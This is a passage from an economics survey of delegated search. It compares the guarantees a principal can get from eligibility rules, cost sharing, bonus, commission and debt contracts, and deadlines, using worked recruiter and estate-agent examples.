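With H = 100 the firm's share is 50.3 per cent, and it falls towards one half as H grows, so no deterministic rule can guarantee more than half. Bechtel and Dughmi prove the bound with this example, which Correa and colleagues also use for the gambler.

The firm would like to hire the star if available and the steady candidate otherwise, but it has to choose one of them, because the recruiter never proposes the star when he can propose the steady candidate. The loss is greatest when the two are worth the same to the firm on average. If the star (worth 10) were available with probability 0.3, the firm would accept only the star and get 3 out of a first-best of 3.7, or 81 per cent. If the probability were 0.01, the firm would take the steady candidate (worth 1) and get 1 out of 1.09, or 92 per cent.

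A principal who can accept some proposals by lottery may escape the dilemma. Suppose the firm promises to hire the star for certain and the steady candidate with probability 0.49. The recruiter values the star at 1 and a 49 per cent chance of placing the steady candidate at 0.98, so he proposes the star when he can. The firm gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.49 = 1.44. This works because the star is worth something to the recruiter. Bechtel and Dughmi show that if the star were worth nothing to him, no lottery would get the firm more than 1, so the worst case is still one half, even with lotteries.

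The firm in this example knows each candidate by name, whereas Kleinberg and Kleinberg's agent draws all his options from the same distribution. They prove that one half is the limit in their setting too. In the example that shows this, almost every draw is ordinary and worth about 1 to the principal, while a rare draw is worth about H. The agent prefers any ordinary option to any rare one, and the probability that n draws include a rare one is about 1/H. The first-best is again close to 2.

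In this version, ordinary options differ very slightly in x, so the principal can accept only a narrow range of them and hope that the agent sometimes has the prize and no other eligible option. But if the range is wide enough to give her a reliable fallback, he nearly always has an ordinary option to propose instead of the prize, and if it is narrower, she usually has no fallback. With ten draws and a very large H, the best compromise gives her 1.04 out of 2, and this small gain disappears with more draws.

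### When the agent's tastes have nothing to do with hers

The worst cases depend on an agent who likes exactly the options that crowd out the good ones. But recruiters may well care about things that have no bearing on the job, such as how readily a candidate returns calls. If x and y are independent, the agent's favourite eligible option is, from the principal's point of view, a random pick from the eligible ones. She can then guarantee herself 1 − 1/e of the first-best, or about 63 per cent, while still checking only x.

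The threshold for this is the level that at least one of the n draws passes with probability 1 − 1/e. Each draw then passes with probability q = 1 − e^(−1/n), which is slightly less than 1/n. To show that the principal gets at least 63 per cent of the best option's average value, it is enough to show that, for every value v, the chance that the proposal is worth more than v is at least 0.63 times the chance that the best option is.

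For v below the threshold, the proposal is worth more than v whenever any option passes, which has probability 0.63. This is at least 0.63 times the probability that the best option is worth more than v, since no probability exceeds 1. For v above the threshold, an option that passes is worth more than v with probability Pr(x > v)/q, so the proposal is worth more than v with probability 0.63 × Pr(x > v)/q. This is at least 0.63 × n × Pr(x > v) because q is below 1/n. The best of n options is worth more than v with probability at most n × Pr(x > v), so the proposal is again at least 0.63 times as likely as the best option to be worth more than v.

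This argument needs a threshold that options pass with exactly the right probability, so x must not bunch at particular values. *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2024) points out that this condition is essential. If x does bunch, a plain threshold guarantees only one half, even with independent draws from a single distribution.

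Suppose a recruiter looks at a hundred people, each worth 100 to the firm with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise worth 1. The first-best payoff is 1.99. The firm gets 1.01 on average if it accepts anyone, and 0.995 if it accepts only those worth 100. It would like to accept about one in a hundred of the ordinary candidates, but they all look the same. It could announce that it will hire an ordinary candidate only if he was born on one of four particular days of the year. This raises its expected payoff to 1.27, or 64 per cent of the first-best. The firm then fills its post about two times in three. When there is an exceptional candidate, the recruiter proposes that person about 60 per cent of the time.

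Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that if the principal can also check y, her guarantee rises to about 0.745 when n is large. Her threshold on x depends on where y falls in the distribution of the agent's tastes. She accepts almost nothing at the top of his ranking, a growing share further down, and everything at the very bottom. A differential equation determines these shares, which depend only on n. This is the rising bar b(y) that Armstrong and Vickers derived. The gambler likewise is choosy early on and accepts more as time runs out.

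For modest n, the proven guarantee is below the headline 0.745. It is 0.745 × (1 − 6/n), which exceeds the simpler guarantee of 0.63 only when n reaches 40. Checking y still doesn't hurt the principal when n is small, since she can always ignore it.

The figure of 0.745 comes from the gambler's problem with identically distributed values. According to a history of the problem by Correa and colleagues, Hill and Kertz identified the worst distributions in 1982, and Kertz showed in 1986 that no gambler can be sure of more than 0.745 against them. In 2017, Correa and co-authors found a rule that guarantees 0.745.

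The principal can't beat that figure either, which Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove by running the reduction backwards. Suppose some eligible set did guarantee her more. A gambler could then draw n random numbers as values of y, sort them from high to low, and attach one to each value of x as it arrives. By accepting the first pair in the eligible set, he would get exactly what she gets, but no gambler can guarantee that much. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that 1 − 1/e is the limit for a principal who can't check y.

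The three guarantees ask for different things.

| Share of the first-best | Relation between x and y | What she checks | What she must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Any | x | n and the distribution of x |
| 1 − 1/e, about 0.63 | Independent, no bunching | x | n and the distribution of x |
| About 0.745 for large n | Independent, no bunching | x and y | n and the distributions of x and of y |

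### Ten ordinary draws

All these numbers describe the worst distribution for the principal, and most distributions are kinder. Suppose the agent makes ten draws, with x uniform between 0 and 1. The first-best is the average of the highest of ten uniform values, 10/11 or 0.91. If x and y are independent and she sets a minimum of θ, some option passes with probability 1 − θ¹⁰, and the proposal is then worth (1 + θ)/2 on average. Her payoff is

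(1 − θ¹⁰)(1 + θ)/2.

The table gives this payoff for several thresholds. For comparison, the last column gives her payoff when the agent's tastes are the exact reverse of hers (y = 1 − x), so he always proposes the worst option she will accept.

| Her rule | θ | Payoff, independent tastes | Payoff, opposed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Median of the best x | 0.933 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
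| Threshold from the 1 − 1/e proof | 0.905 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half the average of the best x | 0.455 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Balanced threshold | 0.642 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Best threshold for independent tastes | 0.725 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| First-best | | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With the best threshold, the principal gets 91 per cent of the first-best. If she can also check y, the best rule uses a threshold that falls from 0.84 for the options the agent likes most to zero for those he likes least. This rule gives her 0.85, a small gain from the extra information.

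If tastes are independent, the median threshold does slightly worse than having no rule at all, because it leaves her with nothing half the time. That risk is worth taking when the agent might otherwise propose a favourite over a rare option worth a hundred times the usual one. But here no option is worth more than 1, and leaving the post empty is far worse for her than hiring a decent candidate who isn't quite the best. With a threshold of 0.725, she ends up with nothing only 4 per cent of the time.

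A principal who knows her distribution has little reason to use the thresholds from the proofs, because the distribution she needs to compute them also lets her compute the best threshold for her own case. The half guarantee still applies to that threshold, since it can't do worse than the median one. Among the thresholds that come with a proof, the balanced one performs best here.

The last column, where the agent wants the opposite of what she wants, is more surprising. If she accepts anything, she gets 0.09, the average of the worst of ten draws. With a minimum of 0.725, which she might have chosen because she thought his tastes were harmless, she gets 0.77. The best minimum against him is 0.768, which gives her 0.78. On average, two or three options are above the minimum, and all of them are good, so she loses little when he picks the worst. In this example, a principal who knows the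 market well can be quite wrong about the agent and still do almost as well.

### What the comparison leaves out

The first-best assumes that the principal could make the same n draws herself. Kleinberg and Kleinberg acknowledge that she often couldn't, and they use it as a reference point. A firm usually hires a recruiter because its own staff don't have the time or the contacts to find ten candidates. If the firm could find only k people itself, it would get k/(k + 1) on average in the uniform case, which is 0.80 for four people and 0.83 for five. Leaving ten draws to a recruiter with independent tastes gives the firm about as much as making five draws itself, so a firm that could make only two or three should delegate, even though it loses 9 per cent against the first-best.

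The comparison also assumes that the principal knows n. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) treats the number of options as given and describes this as standard for the subject, although Armstrong and Vickers allowed it to be random. A random number makes it harder to guarantee the principal a good result. Suppose x is uniform and independent of y, and the agent is equally likely to have one option or a hundred. If she knew which, she would accept anything in the first case and require at least 0.95 in the second, for an average of 0.73. If she has to set one threshold for both cases, the best choice is 0.5, which gives her an average of 0.56. She then rejects a lone option half the time, and an agent with a hundred options proposes a mediocre one.

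*IID Prophet Inequality with Random Horizon* (2024) studies the same difficulty for a gambler who knows only the distribution of n. A single threshold still guarantees one half if that distribution belongs to certain families or if n doesn't vary much, but not in general. The guarantee can fail when the distribution has a decreasing hazard rate, which means that the more values the gambler has seen, the less likely the next one is to be the last. The number of suitable people each recruiter knows has roughly this kind of distribution in a market where most recruiters know one and a few know hundreds. The guarantee also assumes that the number of draws is independent of their values, which would be false if well-connected recruiters also knew better people.

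Finally, in the model the agent makes all n draws. If draws are free he has no reason to stop early, since another option can only improve his choice. But a recruiter who spends time or money on each draw may well stop at five instead of ten, and the principal can't tell from the single proposal she sees. If she sets her minimum at 0.725 for ten draws and he makes only five, the chance that he has nothing eligible rises from 4 to 20 per cent and her payoff falls from 0.83 to 0.69. If she had known, she would have lowered the minimum to 0.585 and got 0.74.

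## What changes when looking costs the agent effort?

When looking takes no effort, a principal can set a strict rule for which options she will accept without worrying that the agent will give up. When each look takes effort, the agent weighs that effort against what he can expect to gain, and he gains only from options she will accept. Without bonuses, the only reward she can offer him is the chance to get an option he likes, and every option she rules out makes that reward smaller. So a strict rule improves the proposals of an agent who searches, but it can also make him search less or not at all.

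### Searching until something good enough turns up

Armstrong and Vickers, whose basic model gives the agent his options from the start, also studied an agent who has to find them. In the simplest version, each look costs him C and turns up one option, an independent draw from a known distribution. He can go on for as long as he likes. An unsuccessful look leaves him exactly where he was before, so he keeps the same standard throughout and proposes the first eligible option that is worth at least U to him. His reservation value U solves

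E[(y − U)⁺ × (1 if the option is eligible, 0 if not)] = C.

This is Weitzman's equation with the agent's values in place of the principal's, and with ineligible options counted as worthless. U is also the agent's expected gain from the whole search after subtracting the effort of looking. He doesn't start searching if a look is worth less than C to him even when he would take any eligible option.

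The principal's best bar turns out to be a straight line for any distribution of x and y:

b(y) = Z − γ(y − U),

where Z is the value she expects from the search, discounted if she minds waiting, and γ is the weight she has to put on the agent's payoff to keep him searching.

To see why, suppose she has already decided how much to leave the agent and how likely each look should be to end the search. She then wants the eligible options to be worth as much to her as possible on average, provided they are worth enough to him. She can do this by scoring each option by x + γy and accepting those with the highest scores, so the boundary between accepted and refused options is a straight line. The height of the line depends on what happens after a refusal. If the agent barely wants an option (y = U) and she refuses it, he goes on searching, which is worth Z to her, so she should accept it if x is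 at least Z. If he wants it more, she should accept somewhat less than Z, because the prospect of such finds keeps him looking.

In the basic model the bar rose with y, because an agent who proposed a favourite probably had other options to fall back on. Here he has no other options in hand when he proposes, and he would search only if he could hope to find options he likes.

In the uniform example, x lies between −1 and 1, y lies between 0 and 1, and the principal puts no weight on the agent's payoff. If nobody minds waiting, she does best to leave him with nothing on average (U = 0), and the line is

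b(y) = 1 − 1.856 × C × (1 + √3 y),

for costs up to about 0.39. The table compares her payoff under this rule with some alternatives.

| Her rule | C = 0.01 | C = 0.1 | C = 0.2 | C = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever is good for her (x ≥ 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The best single bar, the same for every y | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The best line | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
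| She searches herself and pays for each look | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0 |

Suppose each look takes the agent effort worth 0.3 to him. If the principal accepts only options that are good for her, he won't search. Half of all options pass her test, and those are worth 0.5 to him on average, so a look gains him only 0.25. A stricter rule would also stop him from searching, so she has to accept some options that hurt her. Under the best line, she accepts a loss of up to 0.52 on an option the agent likes as much as possible, but refuses an option worth 0.4 to her if it is worth nothing to him. When looking took no effort, she refused some options that were good for her and never accepted one that hurt her.

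Most of the gain again comes from setting the right level, and the slope adds little. In the last row, she does better through an agent than by searching herself, even though his tastes differ from hers, because he makes the effort of looking and she doesn't count it.

An authority that weighs profits and consumer gains equally (α = 1) does count them. The line then applies to v, the gain to consumers, and γ is about 0.87 when looks cost little enough. Adding the companies' profit to both sides turns the line into a minimum total gain that hardly varies with profit. If each look costs the companies 0.1, the authority should require a total gain of 0.92 from a merger they barely want and 1.02 from the most profitable one. If it costs 0.2, the figures are 0.64 and 0.76. When companies have to work to find mergers, a total-welfare test with a minimum gain is therefore close to the best rule,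 and the minimum should be lower where good partners are hard to find.

Armstrong and Vickers also let the agent choose how hard to work. Options then arrive at random times, more often if he makes more effort, and each increase in effort is a greater burden than the last. If nobody minds waiting, he works at the pace that minimizes his expected burden per option found, whatever the principal's rule. If delay matters, he works harder the more he stands to gain, so leniency also speeds up the search. In the uniform example, with a burden that rises with the square of effort and extreme impatience on both sides, her best rule is to accept an option worth y to him if it gives her at least b(y) = −0.62y. She therefore accepts any option that is good for her, and a loss of up to 0.62 on his favourites. If effort made no difference to how fast options arrived, an impatient principal would refuse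 exactly the options that are bad for her. A very patient one can wait for something close to perfect.

A principal can also get an agent to work by restricting his choices rather than being lenient. Armstrong and Vickers contrast their result with a model by Szalay, in which the two sides want the same thing but the agent has to spend effort to learn which decision is right. In that model, the principal may do best to forbid the safe decisions in the middle. The agent must then choose between extremes, where a mistake does more harm, so he makes the effort to learn which is right.

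The principal might also regulate the search itself. Armstrong and Vickers leave open whether a deadline would help her. In *Optimal delegated search with learning and no monetary transfers*, Bajoori and Wirtz (2022) study a principal whose agent knows more about prices than she does. They find that, under some conditions, she should let him choose from a menu of rules, each with a fixed threshold and a minimum number of offers, rather than impose a single rule with rising thresholds. A minimum number works only if she can tell real offers from invented ones.

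### Options that may not be available

In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the agent doesn't know what he will find until he looks. Kleinberg and Kleinberg study a case in which the principal and the agent both know all the options in advance and are unsure only which are available. An option is available with probability p, in which case it is worth x to the principal and y to the agent. Otherwise it is worth nothing to either. Checking whether an option is available takes the agent effort c, which is subtracted from the principal's payoff as well as his own.

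The principal would check options in descending order of their reservation prices, x − c/p, but the agent checks them in descending order of y − c/p and proposes the first eligible option that is available. She can't change his order, but she can make options ineligible.

In the recruiter example, where checking the star costs 0.05, the first-best is 1.85 and a firm that accepts both candidates gets 1. If the firm accepts only the star, the recruiter checks, because he can expect to gain 0.1, and the firm gets 0.1 × 10 − 0.05 = 0.95. Accepting both is therefore the better rule, and it gives the firm 54 per cent of the first-best.

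Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that there is always an eligible set that gives the principal at least half. They cannot apply the prophet inequality directly, because its gambler sees each value for free. Instead, they use the capped prizes from the later proof of Weitzman's rule, in which each prize counts only up to its reservation price z. They call the capped prize a "covered call" value, after an arrangement in finance where an investor owns a share and has sold somebody the right to buy it at price z. The investor's position is worth the share price or z, whichever is lower.

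By the definition of z, the effort c of opening a box equals the average amount by which its prize exceeds z. Spending c is therefore the same, on average, as opening the box for free and handing over anything above z, whether or not the searcher takes the prize. If she takes it, she ends up with its capped value, and if she leaves behind a prize above z, she also loses the excess. So no searcher can earn more, on average, than the capped value of the option she ends with, and she earns exactly that if she never leaves behind a prize above its z.

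The agent never passes up such an option, since he proposes the first available option he finds. The principal's payoff after costs is therefore what a gambler would get by seeing the capped values for free, in the agent's order, and taking the first that passes the bar. With Samuel-Cahn's threshold as the bar, the gambler gets at least half of the expected highest capped value. Weitzman's rule earns that full expected value, so the principal gets at least half of the first-best.

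The bar that achieves this applies to a candidate's reservation price z, not to her value x. Suppose one candidate is worth 12 to the firm, has a one in ten chance of being available and costs 1 to check, while another is worth 5, has an even chance and costs 0.1. Their reservation prices are 2 and 4.8. With a bar of 3, the firm refuses the candidate worth 12 and accepts the one worth 5, because it doesn't want the recruiter to spend 1 checking someone who is probably unavailable. To set the bar, the firm has to know the cost and the odds for each candidate. It also has to refuse the more valuable candidate even if the recruiter finds that she is available.

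The proof assumes that c ≤ p·y for every option, so the agent would be willing to check any option he knew the principal would accept. Suppose checking the star costs 0.2 instead of 0.05. The star is still well worth checking for the firm, and the first-best is 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7. But the recruiter would spend 0.2 for an expected gain of 0.1, so he never checks the star, and a firm that accepts only the star gets nothing. Accepting both candidates still gives the firm 1, or 59 per cent of the first-best, but only because the steady candidate happens to be good enough. If the star were worth 100, the first-best would be 10.7 and the firm would still get 1. No eligible set can make the agent check an option that costs him more than he expects to gain, and the assumption rules out such options.

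Sometimes the agent can check only n of the m options. The best search is then hard to work out even for a principal who does it herself, because what to check next depends on what has already failed and how many checks remain. Kleinberg and Kleinberg have her draw up a shortlist of n options in advance. By a theorem of Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, some fixed shortlist has an expected highest capped value of at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of what the best flexible search can reach. The agent can check every option on the shortlist, so the earlier rule gives her at least half of that value, or about 0.316 of the first-best. This figure multiplies two worst cases that need not occur together, so she will often do better.

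### When a look can turn out in several ways

In the model with known options, any outcome of a look that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, because both get something if the option is available and nothing if it isn't. Usually a look has more possible outcomes. A recruiter who interviews a candidate may find that the candidate suits the firm, the recruiter, both or neither.

Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022) show in *Delegated Pandora's Box* that the guarantee then disappears. As a small version of their example, suppose the recruiter can look at ten people, and each look costs him 0.95 and the firm another 0.95. Each person is worth 10 to the firm with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. Independently, each is worth 200 to the recruiter with probability 1/200 and otherwise nothing. A look is therefore worth 1 on average to each side, which is 0.05 more than it costs.

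If the firm searched for itself, it would stop at the first person worth 10 and net 0.33 on average. If it instead delegates and accepts only people worth 10, the recruiter's expected gain from a look falls from 1 to 0.1, far below his cost, so he does nothing. To get him to look at a candidate, the firm has to promise to accept that candidate whenever he wants to place them, even when they are useless to the firm.

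The firm can still decide only how many people the agent may look at. If it allows one, it nets 0.05. If it allows more, the agent doesn't stop when he finds someone worth 10 to the firm, because he may still find his own prize, and the firm bears the cost of the extra looks. With two people, the firm no longer gains anything. The most it can get is therefore 0.05, about 15 per cent of the first-best. In the version with a hundred people, it gets less than 2 per cent, and its share shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of people, n, grows.

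The example depends on each look costing nearly as much as it is worth. If a look cost 0.05 instead of 0.95, the recruiter would search even if the firm accepted only people worth 10. He would still look at more people than the firm would like, but this would hardly matter at such a low cost, and the firm would get about 97 per cent of the first-best. So the result rules out only a guarantee that holds for every search cost.

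Bechtel and colleagues then varied who bears the search effort and how much of it they bear. The table gives the principal's guaranteed share of the first-best when she needs one option out of n.

| Who pays for a look | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| Both sides, and a look can turn out in more than two ways | None: it can fall like 1/n |
| The principal alone | None: it can fall like 1/n^(1/4) |
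| Both sides, at 1/√n of the original cost | None: it can fall like 1/√n |
| The principal alone, at half the original cost | 1/2 |
| Both sides, in proportions that the principal sets for each option | At least 1/8, and no more than about 1/2 |

If the firm pays for the search, it can refuse people who are useless to it without driving the recruiter away, but he then has no reason to limit his search. Suppose there are 10,000 people, each worth 100 to the firm with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, and looking at each person costs 0.8. If the firm searched for itself, it would look at 100 people on average and net 100 − 80 = 20. A recruiter who pays nothing keeps looking after finding someone suitable, because he may like the next suitable person more. The firm does best by letting him consider only 22 or 23 people, which nets it 2.2.

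Lower costs alone don't solve the problem either. In an example from Bechtel and colleagues with 10,000 people, each look costs each side a hundredth of what it would have cost the firm to look for itself. One look in a hundred turns up someone who suits the recruiter, and one in 10,000 someone who suits the firm. The recruiter still won't search unless the firm accepts people who suit only him, and he then usually finds one and stops long before he meets someone who suits the firm. The firm gets about 6 per cent of the first-best. Choosing the eligible set at random doesn't help here, though Bechtel and colleagues leave open whether more elaborate lotteries would.

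Together, the two changes guarantee the principal at least half of the first-best at full price. The proof resembles the one for free looks. Let θ be the median of the highest capped value, and consider only options whose reservation price is at least θ. Let S be their expected total excess over θ and K the cost of looking at all of them. Capping the prizes accounts for the costs, so the first-best is at most θ + S − K. The principal accepts any of these options worth at least θ. At worst the agent looks at all of them, and the principal pays K/2. As before, she gets at least (θ + S)/2 from the proposal, so she keeps at least (θ + S − K)/2, which is at least half of the first-best. In the example with 10,000 people, halving the cost to 0.4 lets the firm allow about 90 looks and net 23.5, more than the 20 it could make alone at full price. A recruiter who already knows the people in his trade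 might well be able to check them for half of what the firm would pay.

The principal has the most control when she splits the cost separately for each option. She chooses her bar and works out how much the agent can expect to gain from looking at each option under that bar. She asks him to pay that much of the cost, up to all of it, and pays the rest herself. In the example with ten people, the firm could accept only those worth 10, have the recruiter pay 0.1 per look, and pay the other 0.85 itself. It would net 0.98, three times what it could make alone, because the recruiter bears part of the cost. Where the star costs 0.2 to check and is worth 100, a firm that pays half the cost and accepts only the star gets 9.9 out of 10.7. In general, though, the guarantee can't exceed about one half. In cases like the original two-candidate example, looks cost so little that the firm can't steer the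 recruiter by sharing the cost.

To share costs well, the principal has to know how much the agent can expect to like each option. Bechtel and colleagues prove that no fixed share is safe without this knowledge. When looking was free, she could secure half of the first-best without knowing anything about his tastes. The scheme also leaves him indifferent between looking and stopping, and assumes he then does what she prefers. If the firm charged him 0.09 a look instead of 0.1, he would gain a little from every further look and would keep looking after finding someone worth 10. The firm's best option would then be to let him look at only two people, and its payoff would fall from 0.98 to 0.18.

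The principal must also know which options the agent investigated, or she will pay for searches that never happened. Postl (2004), in *Delegated Search*, studies this problem with a principal who must choose between two options and an agent who can learn the value of each with the same fixed effort. She sees neither his effort nor what he learned, only the value of the option she ends up with. He is therefore tempted to investigate one option, make up a report on the other and charge for both.

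Postl lets the principal write a contract with payments and finds a condition under which she still reaches the first-best. If the condition fails, the search may be less efficient than if she had searched herself, even when the contract gives the agent no more than his costs. Beyhaghi and Cai count his paper among the earliest to use Weitzman's ideas to design a delegated search.

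## How should the principal pay for search she cannot see?

If the principal pays for each look, the agent can charge her for looks he never made. She can avoid this by paying for what he delivers, which she can see. In the simplest case, the agent has no favourites. He gets y = 0 from every option and cares only about his pay and effort. He makes as many independent draws as he likes from a distribution that both sides know, and each draw costs him c. The principal can't see how many draws he makes or which options he rejects, but she can check x for the option he delivers. She keeps to the contract she has offered.

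### A bonus for a good enough find

If the principal searched for herself at the same cost, she would follow Weitzman's rule and stop at the first option worth at least the reservation price z. Her expected result after costs would also be z. She can get the same result through the agent by promising him nothing for an option worth less than z, and a fixed bonus for any other:

bonus = c / Pr(x ≥ z).

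The agent needs 1/Pr(x ≥ z) draws on average to find such an option, so the bonus exactly covers his expected effort.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.02. The threshold z solves (1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so z = 0.8. One draw in five reaches 0.8 on average, so the agent expects to make five draws and spend 0.1, and a bonus of 0.1 covers this. The option he delivers is worth 0.9 on average, so the principal nets 0.8, as much as if she had searched herself.

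The agent earns no bonus for delivering an option worth 0.7. Once he has found one worth 0.81, he has no reason to go on, because 0.95 would earn him the same bonus. A run of failures doesn't change his decision, because even after ten of them the next draw still costs 0.02 and has a one-in-five chance of earning 0.1.

At this bonus the agent is indifferent about every draw, so in practice the principal should pay a little more. A bonus of 0.11 costs her 0.01 more than necessary, but at 0.09 the agent wouldn't search at all and she would lose the whole 0.8. A principal who isn't sure what a draw costs him should therefore err on the generous side.

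Ulbricht points out that many other contracts lead to the same search. For example, the principal could sell the agent the whole project for 0.8 and let him keep whatever he finds. He would then search exactly as she would. But he would need 0.8 in cash, and he would lose money whenever the search went badly. Under the bonus contract, he never pays her anything, and his pay doesn't depend on how far the option he finds exceeds the bar.

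### Why a commission does worse

Recruiters and estate agents often work for a percentage instead. Suppose the agent in the example gets 6 per cent of x. He bears the full cost of another draw but gets only 6 per cent of any improvement, so he stops at the first option worth at least t, where

0.06 × (1 − t)²/2 = 0.02.

This gives t = 0.18. The agent usually stops after one draw, and what he delivers is worth 0.59 on average. The principal keeps 94 per cent of that, or 0.56. She pays him only 0.036 on average, about a third of the bonus, but she loses far more because he searches less.

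A higher commission makes the agent search longer but leaves the principal a smaller share of the result. The best she can do with a commission is about 15 per cent.

| What the agent earns | He stops at | Average draws | Agent's net gain | Principal's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 for any option | Anything | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 6 per cent of x | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 15 per cent of x | 0.48 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
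| 50 per cent of x | 0.72 | 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 for any option worth at least 0.8 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Everything above 0.8 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 0.80 |

The commission does badly because the agent earns most of it for finding any option at all. At 15 per cent, he earns 0.072 for an option worth 0.48 and only 0.078 more for the best possible option. Under the last two contracts, he earns nothing unless he finds an option worth at least 0.8.

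In the last row, the principal takes the first 0.8 of the option's value, like a lender collecting a fixed repayment, and the agent keeps the rest. The agent's expected gain from a draw is then E[(x − 0.8)⁺], the expression in Weitzman's equation, which equals the cost of the draw.

*Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) shows that a debt contract of this kind has a further advantage when the principal doesn't know everything the agent could try. The principal in the paper knows one of the agent's projects and judges each contract by the worst that could happen, whatever other projects he may have. Suppose that, besides the draws, the agent knows of a safe option worth 0.5 that takes no effort to find. With a 15 per cent commission, he delivers it straight away, because he stops searching once he has anything worth more than 0.48, and the principal nets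 0.43. Under the debt contract, the safe option earns him nothing, so he goes on drawing and she still gets 0.8.

The flat bonus also protects the principal against that safe option, but not against one worth 0.81. The agent would deliver it at once and collect 0.1, leaving her 0.71. Under a debt contract he collects 0.01 and she gets 0.8. Durandard and colleagues find that every contract that maximizes her worst-case payoff pays the agent only when the value he delivers exceeds some minimum. If he can draw repeatedly from the same project, as here, plain debt is the only such contract. If he dislikes risk, they recommend capping what he can earn, which brings the contract closer to a flat bonus.

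### What estate agents do with their own houses

A US estate agent earns less from a better offer than a 6 per cent commission suggests. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* explains that the buyer's agent and the seller's agent usually split the commission equally, and each gives about half of his share to his firm. The seller's agent therefore keeps about 1.5 per cent. If he persuades a client to wait for an offer $10,000 higher, the client gains most of the $10,000 and he gains about $150.

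A real estate agent who sells his own house keeps the whole gain from a higher price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, studied 98,000 house sales in the suburbs of Chicago, including about 3,300 in which agents sold their own houses. The agents' houses sold for 3.7 per cent more than comparable houses they sold for clients, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, that price difference is worth $11,100 to the owner and $167 to the agent selling it for him.

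The search model can reproduce the price gap. Suppose offers for a house are spread evenly between $280,000 and $320,000, and getting each one takes the agent effort worth $125, a figure chosen to match the gap. For his own house, he holds out for about $316,800 and gets $318,400 on average. For a client's, he accepts anything above $294,200 and gets $307,100 on average, a gap of 3.7 per cent. But the model also implies that he looks at nearly thirteen offers for his own house and only one or two for the client's. The 9.5-day difference in time on the market is too short for that many extra offers, unless they arrive about once a day. Saving effort probably explains only part of the price gap.

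Besides owning better houses, agents may be in less of a hurry to move than their clients, which would explain both the higher price and the longer wait. Levitt and Syverson's own explanation is that agents know more than their clients and talk them into selling too cheaply and too quickly. The gaps are larger where houses vary more, which seems to support this, but the search model predicts the same pattern even if both sides know the market equally well. Where houses vary more, offers for any one house probably vary more too, so an agent who stops early costs his client more. If offers in the example were spread only between $290,000 and $310,000, the price gap would shrink to 2.7 per cent.

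In a similar 2005 study, which Ulbricht also cites, Rutherford and co-authors found that agents sold their own houses for 4.5 per cent more than their clients' houses, but no faster or slower. The price gap is easier to explain by the agents having better knowledge or better houses than by a longer search.

Ulbricht partly defends percentage fees. A recruiter usually knows the salary before he starts searching, and a letting agent knows the rent. A percentage of a known salary is a fixed amount, so the recruiter in effect earns a bonus for finding someone suitable. The defence doesn't cover house sales, where the agent's effort is supposed to raise the price.

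### An agent without money, and a deadline

In the benchmark the agent pays for his own draws and recovers the money from the bonus. An agent without savings can't do this, so the principal has to pay for the draws as he goes, and he may keep the money instead of searching. She also can't fine him if he fails, because limited liability rules out negative payments.

*A theory of delegated search for the best alternative* (Lewis 2012) shows that when effort is hidden, the best contract has deadlines, with bonuses for finishing early. To see why, suppose in the uniform example that the principal gives the agent 0.02 at the start of each round, which he can spend on a draw or keep. With no deadline, he keeps the money every round and never draws. So she sets a deadline of six rounds and accepts anything worth at least 0.6, which a draw reaches with probability 0.4.

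In the last round a bonus of 0.05 is just enough to make him search, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If he finds something in the round before, he loses the last round, which is worth 0.02 to him, so that round's bonus has to be 0.02 higher. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the bonuses from first to last are 0.15, 0.13, 0.11, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05.

The agent now expects to gain 0.12 from the contract, or 0.02 for each round the principal allows. She sets a deadline, even though each draw is worth making, because a seventh round would cost her another 0.02 in higher bonuses and she would seldom need it. She nets 0.595, compared with 0.8 when the agent could pay for the search himself. If she left the bar at 0.8, she would net only 0.51 even with the best deadline, because a stricter bar needs more rounds.

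Lewis finds that the principal's ability to delegate depends on the agent's initial resources and on his luck. In the example, if the agent could put down a deposit of 0.12, the principal could recover everything she has to leave him. If he could pay for his own draws, he would need no deadline. Luck matters because the contract ends after six failures, even though a seventh draw would still be worth making. If the agent expects the principal to allow more draws after the sixth failure, he will not work hard in the first six rounds.

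When the two sides can't describe in advance what would count as a good find, Lewis proposes an option to buy, which lets the principal take what the agent offers at an agreed price but doesn't oblige her to. If they can partly describe it, ordinary pay for performance is best. An option to buy works only if the principal loses something by waiting. If the agent bore the whole cost of the search and there were no deadline, she could refuse a find worth 0.9 and wait for one worth 0.95, so the agent would never agree to start.

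### When time is running out

Deadlines can also come from outside, as when a firm must fill a post before the season starts. Zorc, Tsetlin, Hasija and Chick study this case in *The When and How of Delegated Search* (2025). Their agent has a fixed number of periods to search and could earn money elsewhere. The principal must take an option at once or lose it. The best contract pays the agent a fixed fee for each period and a bonus for an acceptable find. The bonus falls over time, while the range of acceptable finds widens.

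Both changes appear in the uniform example with five rounds, assuming the agent needs no fee because he can pay for his draws and has no other work. In the last round the principal should accept any option, because otherwise she gets nothing. That round is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 to her, so in the fourth round she should accept only options worth at least 0.48. She sets the thresholds for earlier rounds the same way, working backwards. In each round the bonus is 0.02 divided by the chance that a draw is acceptable.

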